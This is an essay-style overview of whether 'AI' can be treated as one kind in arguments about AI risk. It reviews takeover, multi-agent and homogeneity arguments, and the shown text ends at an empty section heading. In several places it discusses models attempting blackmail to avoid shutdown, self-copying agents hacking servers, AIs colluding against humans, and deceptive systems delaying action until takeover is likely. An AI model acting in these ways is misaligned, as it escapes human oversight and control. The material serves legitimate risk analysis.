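# Treating AI systems as one kind in arguments about AI risk

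## What does it mean to treat AI systems as one kind?

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often say that AI will seek power, deceive its makers, or remain a tool. The term "AI" covers many systems. Several companies build them, customers set them up for different jobs with different tools, and many copies run at once. A *class claim* is a statement about what "AI" or "AIs" will do that leaves open which of these systems it covers. Both alarming and reassuring arguments contain class claims. How much an argument can rely on a class claim depends on what the claim means and how alike the systems are.

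"AI will seek power" has four readings:

- at least one system will seek power;
- a typical system will;
- every system will;
- the systems together will.

Linguists call unquantified sentences like "AI will seek power" generics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, generics carry no information about how many members of a kind have the property. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about 1% of ticks do, and they reject "humans are right-handed" although more than 90% of humans are. Someone who agrees that "AI will seek power" may therefore be accepting a claim about rare systems or about nearly all of them.

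The "together" reading differs from the others in how a claim applies to AI systems, as well as in how many it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) separates distributive predicates from collective ones. "Is on the table" is distributive because some apples are on the table if and only if each apple is. "Form a circle" is collective because people can form a circle even though no single person does. "Seek power" can be used either way, and a speaker can switch between the two uses without noticing.

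### Four systems in one company

Suppose a company runs four *deployed systems*. A deployed system is a model together with the instructions, tools, memory and permissions it has in use. A model is a trained network with a fixed set of weights, which are the numbers set by training. One system writes code, one answers help-desk questions, one buys supplies and one schedules the company's servers. The coding and help-desk systems run the same model. The purchasing system runs a later release from the same developer, and the scheduling system runs another developer's model. Here, a system "seeks power" if, given the chance, it takes permissions, money or computing capacity beyond what its task needs. This narrow definition makes the readings easy to check.

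| What happens | At least one seeks power | A typical one does | Every one does | They do together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the coding system takes extra access | True | False | False | False |
| All but the scheduling system take extra access, each for its own task | True | True | False | False |
| All four take extra access and compete for the same servers | True | True | True | False |
| None takes extra access, but each treats another's output as approval | False | False | False | They gain power; they seek it only if they coordinate |

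Suppose a company uses four AI systems, and only the coding system seeks power. One employee could say that AI seeks power and another could deny it, even if they agree on all the facts. If all four systems seek power but compete with each other for servers, they are not seeking it jointly. A manager who infers from their similar behavior that they are working together will look for a conspiracy that does not exist.

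In the last row, by contrast, the four systems together gain power that none of them holds alone. Each stays within its task, yet after some months they can order and run new servers without a human signing off at any step. Whether they also *sought* this power depends on whether they *coordinated*, meaning that they chose their actions in light of one another's so as to reach a joint result. Two systems that act alike because they share a design have not coordinated. A claim that systems collectively gain power therefore requires less than a claim that they collectively seek it. This difference matters for arguments about *takeover*, meaning that one or more AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse.

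Calling a behavior "typical" of AI systems requires choosing what to count. In the row where everything except the scheduling system takes extra access, this behavior appears in three of the four deployed systems, two of the three models, and the products of one of the two developers. "Most AI systems seek power" is then true if one counts systems but not if one counts developers.

The readings also differ in what evidence can support them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "tigers are on the front lawn" entails "animals are on the front lawn", but "tigers are striped" does not entail "animals are striped". Similarly, an experiment in which one model attempts blackmail proves that at least one AI system has attempted blackmail, but by itself it proves nothing about typical AI systems. The law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses both wordings.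 Its introduction says that, under the right conditions, "today's AIs will attempt blackmail to avoid shutdown". Some pages later, it says that "frontier systems sometimes attempted" it in simulations that set their goals against each other. The later wording is much closer to what an experiment on particular models can show.

Generics are still legitimate, and scientists use them constantly. *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, Lemeire's account of the role such sentences play in research, gives the example "Americans overestimate social class mobility". A class claim is a problem when an argument depends on one reading of it and the evidence supports another.

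### At what level are two systems the same?

The company's coding and help-desk systems were "the same AI" in one sense and different in another, so we need to distinguish what "an AI" can refer to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which part of a language model's operation, if any, could count as a mind, and they distinguish several units. The *model* is the abstract function that an architecture and its weights define. It does nothing until hardware runs it. An *instance* is one running copy, with its own context and memory. Successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may serve several conversations in parallel. Rather than identify an instance with a chip, Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. A *model family* is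 the set of models one developer has built in a shared line, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

Commercial names do not always match these units, because a company can deploy one model as two systems with different names. Anthropic sells Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as two products, but its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

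One name can also cover more than one model. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, separate AI classifiers screened requests and sent Claude Opus 4.8, a different model, those about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying Fable 5's abilities. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic promised to tell users each time. Even so, professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting under the Fable name, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

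Two AI products with the same weights can be alike in one property and differ in another. In its safety assessment, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for *misaligned* behaviour, which means pursuing aims or acting in ways that a system's developers and users did not intend and would reject. It found a low level and inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar, because both products use the same model. That inference is sensible for a tendency to deceive, which presumably comes from the weights. It would be a bad inference for hacking ability, because Fable 5's classifiers hand cybersecurity tasks over to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks, far below Mythos 5.

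Two AI systems are the same in the strictest sense when they have identical weights, but even then, as Beckmann and Butlin note, some prompts radically change a model's behaviour. They also describe experiments in which a little extra training on a narrow task, writing insecure code, led a model to take on a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated conversations. Such training changes the weights, though a customer might still think of the result as the same model.

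Two systems can also belong to the same family. Successive releases from one developer may have a recognisable manner, and users do remark that a reply is "so Claude". Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, treats that judgment as a possible sign of a real, stable character, but leaves the hypothesis for experiments to test. Loi also separates recognising a character from identifying its source, since another model or a human parodist can imitate Claude, and Claude can follow an instruction to write quite differently. A family manner is weak evidence about the conduct that matters for risk, because two models that sound different may both take extra server access.

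At the looser levels, systems may have different developers but share a training method, a role or a set of incentives. Two rival firms may both train on human text and then reward success at tasks with checkable answers. Two unrelated models may both work as purchasing agents with the same permissions, or both operate where they are replaced if they miss a target. Arbel and colleagues name six inputs that shape an agent's goals: the training data, the examples and rewards of alignment training, the rewards for solving checkable problems, the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's request, and the environment. Training fixes the first three before anyone uses the model. The other three vary between deployments, so copies of one model can end up with different goals. Different models can also end up with similar goals.

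Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030, in which a householder lets a Claude agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT-based service, sends out a cluster of cheap Qwen agents and works with the household's Alexa. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using access points that belong to a defence contractor. One could count the eighteen Claudes as one AI actor or as eighteen, and the GPT service as separate or as part of a single team. Arbel and colleagues want the count to depend on goals, and they compare the agents to identical twins, Anna and Betty. Punishing Anna does not deter Betty if Betty cares nothing for her, but if both are content whenever either succeeds, a court has to treat them as one party. That seems right for a legal scheme meant to deter. Someone worried about a flaw in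 the weights should count differently, since all eighteen Claudes would carry the flaw whether or not they shared a goal.

*Heterogeneity* here means differences among deployed systems that affect the risk in question. Differences in who can approve a payment often count, while differences in tone rarely do. A *homogeneous population* is a group of agents that all run the same model, and a *mixed population* is a group whose agents run several different models. These terms describe only the models, so agents in a homogeneous population can still behave differently if they have different jobs and tools, and agents in a mixed population can be alike in every respect that matters.

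### The trick question

The best-known warning against claims about AIs as a class comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) says that asking what AIs will be like and what they will do is a trick question, because it assumes that AIs form a "natural class", a group whose members are alike for some common reason. Humans form such a class because evolution conserves parts that other parts depend on, and members of a sexually reproducing species with one brain architecture cannot differ very much from one another. AIs have no such common ancestry. The term "artificial intelligence" covers every possible mind outside a small human region, so having the word is "like having a word for everything that isn't a duck". Two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia. The idea of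 a space of possible minds goes back at least to Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, but Yudkowsky drew a rule of reasoning from it.

One should be slow to say that all minds do something, and equally slow to say that none do, because there are so many possible minds. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion, counting only those that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim that every such mind has some property has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has it has that many chances to be true. The rule applies equally to "no intelligent machine would ever want to harm us" and "every intelligent machine would".

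The argument undermines claims about "every" AI system and makes claims about "at least one" easy to support. It helps little with claims about the "typical" system. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a short restatement of the argument, explicitly leaves room for claims about what most designs would do. It adds that even if most designs have an unwelcome property, someone may still find a special one that lacks it. Neither text bears on what several systems would do together.

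Yudkowsky (2008) wrote on AI for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, warns of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smart enough to improve themselves far surpass human intelligence. This concern is consistent with the idea that nearly any AI design is possible. If that idea is right, intelligence does not guarantee good conduct, and much depends on which design somebody builds.

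Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* opens with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. In an early comment, Phil Goetz accepted that the space of possible minds is vast but rejected this illustration, because sharing a building block does not show how similar two wholes are. He pointed out that every English document contains the word "the", yet *Hamlet* is not much like a restaurant menu. The same objection applies to present-day AI. Large language models share the transformer architecture, but this does not by itself show that they will behave alike.

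A bigger limitation is that the argument is about all possible minds. Under MinibearRex's 2012 rerun of *The Design Space of Minds in General*, a commenter called stcredzero asked about a much smaller set, the AIs that human civilisation could practically discover or invent in the near term. Deployed systems are a smaller set again. A universal claim about the company's four systems has only four chances to fail, compared with the argument's 2 to the power of a trillion. A few developers chose those systems, rather than drawing them at random from all possible minds, and they used related methods and overlapping data and aimed at the same customers. These are some of the reasons to expect the systems to be somewhat alike. They might be as close together as humans are, or form several distant clusters. We can't work out which from the size of the space of possible minds, or from the small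 number of deployed systems, since even a few related systems may differ in the one respect that matters. And because "AI *will* seek power" is about the future, it also covers systems that nobody has built yet, and today's systems are an uncertain guide to those.

A shared cause would justify a claim about actual AI systems as a class. The Alignment Forum, a site for research on aligning AI, observes that one can say a good deal about a human picked at random (that they feel anger, that they speak a language) because the same evolutionary pressures shaped everyone. A claim about "AI" needs a comparable cause, such as shared weights or a shared reward for finishing tasks regardless of the consequences. Yudkowsky similarly asked for behaviour to be explained "as a causal result of a mind's particular constituent makeup". If the shared cause is a defect, it can also produce *correlated failure*,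 in which systems fail on the same occasions more often than independent systems would. This requires no coordination. If the company's coding and help-desk systems both accept the same forged approval, one flaw in their common model is enough to explain it.

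## Which arguments about AI risk depend on the assumption?

We can test whether an argument needs AI systems to be one kind by replacing "the AIs" in its premises with a population of systems that differ from one another and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The population can be like the company's four systems, but larger and more capable.

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out the standard case for worry in three steps, then lists weaknesses in it. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. "Superhuman" here means somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

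1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If they build goal-directed ones, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

The premises about goals concern the typical system, but the conclusion is that a set of systems takes control of the future. A set can do that if one member is strong enough alone, or if enough members work toward compatible goals. A thousand systems with different bad goals would fit the premise but might not meet either condition. Grace imagines a world in which some AI systems play the stock market, some make films, some direct traffic, some try to win an election for the Democrats and some try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. Grace argues that such systems might pursue their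 goals only weakly, but the variety of goals also matters because it leaves the systems without a common project.

Grace also repeats the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end civilisation. Perhaps humans are safe because humans staff corporations, or because corporations are not smart or coherent enough. If so, anyone making the argument about AI has to state those reasons and explain why AI is different. Grace's list of possible explanations should also include disunity. Walmart and Amazon are both formidable, but they spend much of their strength competing with each other.

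### One system is enough

The classic takeover story has a single AI in it, which improves itself or escapes its owners and gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it. It has these premises:

- at least one system has aims that humans would reject, and would take control to achieve them;
- that system gets far ahead of everybody else, other AIs included, before anyone responds;
- a lead of that size is enough for takeover.

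None of this requires a second system to have any aims. Variety even makes the premise about aims easier to satisfy, because each new design is another chance for something to go wrong. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, expects humanity to lose control permanently by 2100, partly because AI capable of this looks practically possible and, given the incentives, somebody will build it if they can, a premise that a single system would satisfy.

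The premise about the lead becomes harder to satisfy. Richard Ngo's *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* includes the claim that the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with broadly human abilities) will arrive in a world that already contains many AIs nearly as good. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defends this by arguing that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build, so if many people are trying to build powerful AI, somebody will build the slightly worse version first. A rogue system would then have near-equals around it, though how much they help depends on the pace of progress. If AI speeds up research so much that a year's lead matters as much as a century's lead does now, AIs that are nearly as good may still fall far short of what is needed.

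Grace doubts that a modest lead in intelligence would be enough for takeover. Humans are powerful mostly because they share discoveries and coordinate, and a genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. We should therefore compare a system somewhat smarter than a human with an individual human, not with a whole society.

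One reply is that an AI system can copy itself. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, describes a system that hacks into enough servers to run a few copies, recruits some human allies, earns money and rents more servers until it has a huge population of copies. But by then the system is many instances that have to work together. In a comment on Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Matthew Barnett criticizes a takeover story by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which "Alex" is sometimes one copy of a model and sometimes all of them. Barnett thinks we should not treat even copies of one model as a single AI by default.

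So the one-system argument can end up depending on a version of the unity assumption. This version is much weaker than assuming unity among all AI systems, because the copies start with the same weights and the original can write their instructions. Anyone whose takeover scenario relies on copies should still state it.

### Harm that no system aims at

A world of varied systems with no common purpose can also go badly. Ngo's list includes the researcher Andrew Critch's claim that a lack of coordination among AGIs is a major source of existential risk. Critch distinguishes one AI serving one person from a society in which many AIs serve many people. Such a society might fail even if every AI does what its user wants. His example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a stock-market plunge that resulted from interactions between rival firms' trading algorithms.

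The fullest treatment is by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report with more than forty authors for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They sort failures by what the agents' goals are and whether we want the agents to cooperate:

- **Miscoordination:** the agents have the same goal and still fail to reach it together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals end up with an outcome that they could have improved for some of them at no cost to the rest.
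- **Collusion:** the agents cooperate where we want them to compete.

Hammond and colleagues ran a driving experiment on miscoordination. They trained one language model on the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The two models had the same goal, but when paired they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each trained model would have done fine with others trained on the same convention.

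Their examples of conflict include a test in which 15 language models had to share fish, pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. For collusion, they cite German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Collusion is the closest of the three failures to joint action, although pricing algorithms can learn without exchanging messages that high prices are profitable.

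Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, which can do damage more or less whatever the agents' goals are:

- some agents know things that others don't;
- a small change in how agents connect can change what the whole network does;
- competition and training can select for bad dispositions;
- systems that adapt to one another can set off feedback loops;
- agents may be unable to make promises that others believe;
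- harmless parts can combine into a whole with new abilities or goals, which they call "emergent agency";
- groups of agents have security holes that single agents lack.

These factors do not require the systems to be different either. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and then answered factual questions about them. Its answers were about 96% correct at the start and less than 60% correct by the eighth rewrite. One model did all the rewriting, and there was no conflict of aims. The company's four systems followed the same pattern, gaining power together because each treated another's output as approval.

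This argument therefore needs almost no change when "the AIs" is replaced, and most versions of it already describe a mixed population. But some explanations of why these harms happen do generalise. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats miscoordination as a technical fault that common standards can fix, but treats conflict and collusion as direct results of the nature of utility-maximising agents. It claims that, under certain conditions, such agents will "inevitably" gravitate toward misaligned behaviour if it benefits them, whatever their safety training. That may be true of perfect maximisers, but Grace points out that no physical system is one, because working out the best possible action takes too much computation. We would have to check each deployed system to find out how closely it resembles a maximiser.

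The argument is weakest on the size of the harm. Ngo has seen little compelling explanation of why interactions among many *aligned* AIs would be catastrophic. Grace and two colleagues raise the same doubt in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*, and know of no case in which such dynamics ended that badly. They add that AI could also help, for example by giving rivals in an arms race better information about who is ahead, which can make racing less attractive. A reader of Ngo's list suggested that the occasions when states came close to nuclear war are a better precedent than the flash crash. That seems right, because the weapons could have ended civilisation without anyone in those crises wanting that outcome.

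### Outnumbered

Karnofsky's main argument is that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they tried. He supposes that they can do anything a person can do from a computer, and takes from a report by Cotra an estimate of the computing power needed to train the first such system. Training takes so much more computing power than running that the developer could use the same amount to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and grow into the billions.

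The argument has four premises: the systems are about as able as skilled humans, they are very numerous, they want to overthrow humanity, and they coordinate to do it. Karnofsky openly assumes the last two to isolate the question of who would win. That is a fair way to argue, but the conclusion that "AI could defeat all of us" depends on those assumptions. Karnofsky considers the objection that no one party can prevail because many companies and governments will have AI. He answers that this balance of power doesn't help if the AIs are willing to coordinate against us. He sees no clear answer to whether they would be, but thinks it reasonably likely that they would share many goals, or find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans, if developers build them all in very similar ways.

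Suppose instead that, of 600 million AI instances, 300 million run one developer's model, 200 million run another's, and the rest run a mixture. Comparing the total with humanity makes sense only if all the instances are on one side. Otherwise, the comparison should be between the largest group that would act together and everyone who would oppose it, which may include other AIs. Humans are not all on one side either, since some might help the AIs for money or under threat.

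Much of the argument still holds, because the estimate was for copies of a single system. Three hundred million copies of one model would be a formidable force even without help from rival models. But because developers build different models, the claim narrows from "the AIs could defeat us" to "the copies of one widely used model could defeat us if they acted together and the other models did not stop them".

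Ngo argues that the owners of an AGI will want to run many copies and connect them so they can share what they learn, which is a reason to expect at least some joint work. We could then think of the whole group as one "collective AGI". When a reader objected that this was a matter for governance, not alignment research, Ngo replied that someone can be confident that one AI system isn't working against them without being confident that the same is true of a thousand copies working together.

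Ngo compares the AI collective to humanity as chimpanzees might see it. No single human was clever enough to take over the world, but millions of humans sharing a culture were. The comparison shows how much power shared knowledge brings, but not that the members of a collective will share an aim. Humans took the chimpanzees' forests without ever agreeing on a plan to do so, while mostly busy with other things, including fighting each other. So the comparison is as much a reason to worry about harm that no AI system aims at as about a united AI population.

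Grace points to a related gap, which is how much AI thinking would go into a takeover. That depends on the total amount of AI thinking, the share of it that is goal-directed, the share of that which serves the systems' own goals, and the share of that which goes into seizing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI does 60% of the world's mental work, half of that is goal-directed, a tenth of the goal-directed part serves goals that nobody intended, and a tenth of that goes into seizing power. Then 0.3% of the world's mental work goes into seizing power. If five groups of systems with incompatible goals divide it equally, each has 0.06%. Counting "AI labour" as one quantity ignores these divisions. Even a small share could be dangerous if the work is much better than ours, but that needs a separate argument.

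### Two parties at war

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) begins from the fact that most conflicts don't end in war. Goldstein, a philosopher, uses "AIs" only for systems that have goals conflicting with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Most claims about AIs as a class don't include a definition of the class, but even two systems that fit Goldstein's definition can be enemies of each other.

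He uses a standard model from the study of war. Parties A and B divide a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner takes what is left. If A would win with probability *p*, then war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from fighting. Any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better than war for both. The range of such deals always has width *d*, the fraction of the pot that war would destroy.

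Goldstein gives three reasons why humans and AIs might fight all the same.

- **They may disagree about the odds.** In the example, no deal can satisfy both sides once A rates its own chances more than 25 percentage points higher than B rates them. AI abilities are hard to measure, and nobody has fought a war like this before.
- **Power may shift.** If AIs grow stronger every year, humans can expect them to reopen any bargain later. That gives humans a reason to attack early, and gives AIs a reason to attack before humans do.
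- **They may lack focal points.** These are obvious stopping places, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, which help to keep a limited war limited. AIs may have no cities or civilians for the two sides to agree to spare.

In this model "the AIs" have to be a party that can bargain, fight and keep a promise. Goldstein recognises that AI systems might not start out as such a party, and describes how they could become one. They could begin with strikes, then pool money for research, vote on joint decisions, and eventually pay for police forces and impose taxes. Without a government they could still fight a guerrilla war, as a loosely organised ethnic group within a country might. He says the analysis covers a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a union of non-identical AIs under some agreement.

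A reader of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that it seems to assume a unified human party and a unified AI party. Goldstein answered that he discusses the issue without resolving it. He thinks the key assumption is that one AI, or several acting collectively, gathers enough power to compete with states. This is weaker than assuming unity among all AIs, because the argument, much like Karnofsky's, requires an AI party but not one that includes every AI.

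Goldstein's three causes of war are not equally plausible in a mixed population of AIs. Disagreement about the odds probably gets worse, because nobody knows who would side with whom. The argument from power shifts is weaker. The AI that is stronger next year may be a different model from the one that made the deal, perhaps from a rival company. The model that made the deal would then be losing power too, and would have the same reason as humans to fear its successor. Humans have Goldstein's reason to distrust a bargain only if they expect later models to side with earlier ones.

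Still, splitting the AI party in two doesn't guarantee peace. Suppose one human party and two AI parties each hold a third of the pot, any two can be sure of beating the third, and war again destroys a fifth of the total. Two allies hold about 0.67 between them before the war and 0.8 after it, so they gain by attacking. Other divisions are no safer, because the two poorest parties can never hold more than two-thirds between them. An equal split becomes safe only if war destroys at least a third of the pot. Two parties always had a deal that both preferred to war, but with three parties and a war that destroys only a fifth, some pair always gains by attacking the third, which may or may not be the humans.

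### Are the worriers "othering" AI?

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that the picture of humans against AIs is a symptom of prejudice. People who fear a group tend to see its members as dangerously different and unite against them, which is called "othering", and Hanson thinks this is happening to AIs. He expects many organisations to supply many AIs, with law and competition pushing each supplier to make its products behave as customers want. He thinks the worst failures would resemble a military coup or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which usually don't threaten the rest of the world.

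Hanson grants that a coalition of AIs and their allies might seize everyone else's property, in what he calls a "grabby" revolution. But any coalition that believes it has a temporary majority of force could try the same. For example, working adults could kill the retired and take their savings. He thinks the threat of punishment and disapproval is the main thing that prevents this, more than morality. Those who start such a revolution should also fear that it would make it easier for others to start the next one against them.

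In Carlsmith's reconstruction of Hanson's argument, people who worry about AI risk fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, break laws, and have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks these expectations are false, so the extra fear is only partiality for one's own group. Carlsmith replies that some differences justify fear. For example, if Bob likes to murder and you don't, you may reasonably worry when Bob gains power. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer from AIs being trained to fit into the human economy that they will have values like ours. He adds that legal protections for humans may stop working once AIs have most of the hard power.

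Hanson argues that human values will also drift, even without AI, until our descendants' values would horrify us. If such drift is a reason to control what AIs value, it seems to be a reason to control what future people value too. Carlsmith concedes that he shares some of Hanson's discomfort with that kind of control.

Barnett commented on the essay that this reply misses half of Hanson's point. Othering also means seeing the out-group as all the same, and Hanson denies that AIs would form a natural, unified coalition. Barnett compares them with smart people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else in a fight but never try, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. Another reader, Nick K., replied that Barnett was assuming many robustly aligned AIs, and that without them the world might look much the same to humans whether or not AIs formed a united coalition.

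Much of this disagreement depends on whether the AIs that Carlsmith describes as having most of the hard power have it as a bloc. If they do, his worry about the law is well founded. If they have it separately, under different owners and with different aims, the law might hold, as it does among armed humans, because each needs protection from the rest. But AIs could keep the law to protect each other without extending its protection to humans, so Nick K. has a point. Hanson also makes a claim about AIs as a class when he says that they "would be designed and evolved to think and act roughly like humans". Even if that were true of nearly all AIs, a powerful exception could still be dangerous.

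### Will other AIs stop a rogue one?

One reassuring argument is that if AIs are not a bloc, an AI that tries to seize control will meet resistance from other AIs as well as from humans, because most AIs serve people who benefit from the present order. Barnett adds that conspirators have to tell others about their plans, and anyone they tell may expose them. An AI trained to catch deception has no special reason to side with a deceiver just because both are AIs.

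"Other AIs will resist" is as much a class claim as "AI will seek power". It requires that enough of the other systems:

- are capable enough, between them, to outweigh the rogue system;
- do not share its aims or the defect that produced them;
- notice what it is doing in time;
- have the permissions and tools to stop it;
- would protect humans rather than come to terms with it.

Suppose the company's purchasing system starts buying servers for its own use. The help-desk system can't stop it because it has no control over purchases. The coding system comes from the same developer as the purchasing system, so it may have acquired the same defect in training. The scheduling system runs another developer's model and could refuse to bring the new servers into use. But it will do so only if someone has assigned it to check purchases and it doesn't treat the purchase order itself as proof of approval.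 At most one of the three "other AIs" can help, as much because of its permissions as because of its model.

This argument needs AI systems that fail in different ways, so that the defenders don't share the rogue's relevant defect, and it needs the defenders to be loyal to humans or to human institutions. Different aims are not enough, because two AIs with different bad aims may find it easier to divide the world than to fight over it, or may join forces against humans, as any pair could in the three-party example.

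The defenders also have to coordinate, so someone who says that AIs' aims are too diverse for them ever to organise a takeover has to explain how the same AIs would organise a defence. One reasonable answer is that defenders can work openly through existing police forces, courts and companies, while plotters have to build their organisation in secret. This advantage shrinks if events move faster than those institutions can, or if the checking systems collude with the systems they check. Hammond and colleagues warn that several proposed safety methods rely on AI systems not cooperating with one another. Finding out whether different systems would cooperate in this way requires evidence about actual models.

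Defenders who are willing and able to stop a rogue AI system may still act too late. The reader who brought up nuclear weapons under Ngo's list also imagined thousands of actors, each a human with an AI, any one of which could destroy everything. In that world, it is little comfort that 999 in every 1,000 would oppose doing so. If a rogue system released an engineered virus, the others could help find the culprit and develop a vaccine, but they could not undo the release. Mutual checking works best against slow projects that need a lot of resources, such as building up a hidden population of copies, because other systems have many chances to notice them.

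The requirement that other AIs lack the rogue AI's defect is the hardest to take for granted. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that advanced AI systems will probably be very similar, including in whether they are aligned. If so, when a defect turns one system against humans, most of the systems meant to stop that system probably have the same defect.

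## Why might advanced AI systems turn out alike?

A claim about AI systems as a class needs a shared cause to support it. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered several in 2020. He cared most about similarity in alignment, and expected nearly all systems deployed at any given time to be aligned or misaligned to about the same degree.

His reasons are mostly about money:

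1. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it. A developer who has trained one will run many copies and adapt them to new jobs with a little extra training, called fine-tuning, instead of starting again.
2. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license that system than to train their own.
3. Those that insist on their own, such as a government that won't depend on a foreign system, can't afford a failed training run. They will follow the recipe that has already worked.
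4. Developers will use the first advanced system to help build the next, or start the next from its weights, so its alignment or misalignment will tend to carry over.
5. Training eventually becomes cheap enough for less careful groups, but by then the leading systems will be too far ahead for a stray one to do much harm.

The company with four AI systems illustrates most of these reasons. Its coding and help-desk systems share a model because sharing is cheap, and the purchasing system's model may have started from the same weights. But the scheduling system runs another developer's model. Several developers now train their own leading models, so licensing hasn't produced a single supplier. The argument that advanced systems will be alike therefore depends heavily on rivals imitating each other.

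If Hubinger is right, it matters a great deal whether the first advanced system is aligned. Developers usually expect to find some faults once a system is in use and fix them in the next release. In his view, an alignment fault would already be in most systems in use, including those helping to build the next release. He also infers that AI systems would coordinate easily because they would have similar structures or even the same weights.

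His most worrying inference is that deception might come without a "warning shot", by which he means a deployed system causing obvious harm in the real world. A deceptive system surrounded by systems with other goals may have to act early, before a rival acts or its developer replaces it. If all the deceptive systems share a goal, they can wait until they are likely to succeed.

### Alike in what?

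One commenter on Hubinger's argument objected that the cost arguments support similar learning algorithms but not similar fine-tuning data, and that alignment may depend a lot on the data. Another expected common learning algorithms but different trained models, because somebody will repeat a successful training run whatever it costs, and because fine-tuning can turn a model into more or less a different one.

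Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning only points it at a task, and that whether it is really trying to do what people ask is already settled by then. The insecure-code experiments that Beckmann and Butlin describe count against this, because a small amount of narrow training changed how a model behaved in unrelated conversations. The usual effect may be small, since most companies fine-tune on more benign material than insecure code, but two systems can still start from one model and end up differently aligned.

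A rival might also copy the parts of a training method that make a system capable and skip the parts that make it safe. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely because anyone building such a system will want it aligned, and copying a known method is the cautious choice. That is plausible for a large company with a reputation to protect, but less so for a group in a hurry. The commenter who raised the point about fine-tuning data also expected systems to be similarly aligned, but on the grounds that people would work to align them. This supports similarity only if that work succeeds.

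On coordination, the same commenter pointed out that humans are built very much alike and still fail to strike bargains. Even identical systems can have conflicting goals if each pursues something for itself or its own user. For example, two copies of one model are in conflict if each is trying to book the last seat on a flight for a different customer. Hubinger accepted that AI systems would have preferences of this kind. He expected bargaining between people with AI assistants to go much better than bargaining with misaligned AIs, which he thought would not exist alongside aligned ones.

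The longest dispute was about warning shots. People deceive each other all the time without waiting until they can take over the world, so why would AI systems wait? A third commenter answered with the case of a mutinous crew. The sailors keep quiet until enough of them are ready, and the captain may notice nothing even though the plot has grown gradually. The sceptic then gave some probabilities, assuming that AI abilities grow gradually and that nobody has solved the problem by the time systems can do each kind of damage:

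| Kind of warning | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A cleaning robot knowingly sweeps dust under the rug | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI running a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major | An AI blows up a building and hides its plan | 60% |
| Attempted takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

Both sides could be right on these numbers, because there could be many small warnings and no failed takeover. Hubinger's argument also leaves out an advantage of similarity. If all systems share a fault, catching one of them reveals something about all the others. In a varied population, people could more easily dismiss the same incident as one product's problem.

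### Do larger models differ less?

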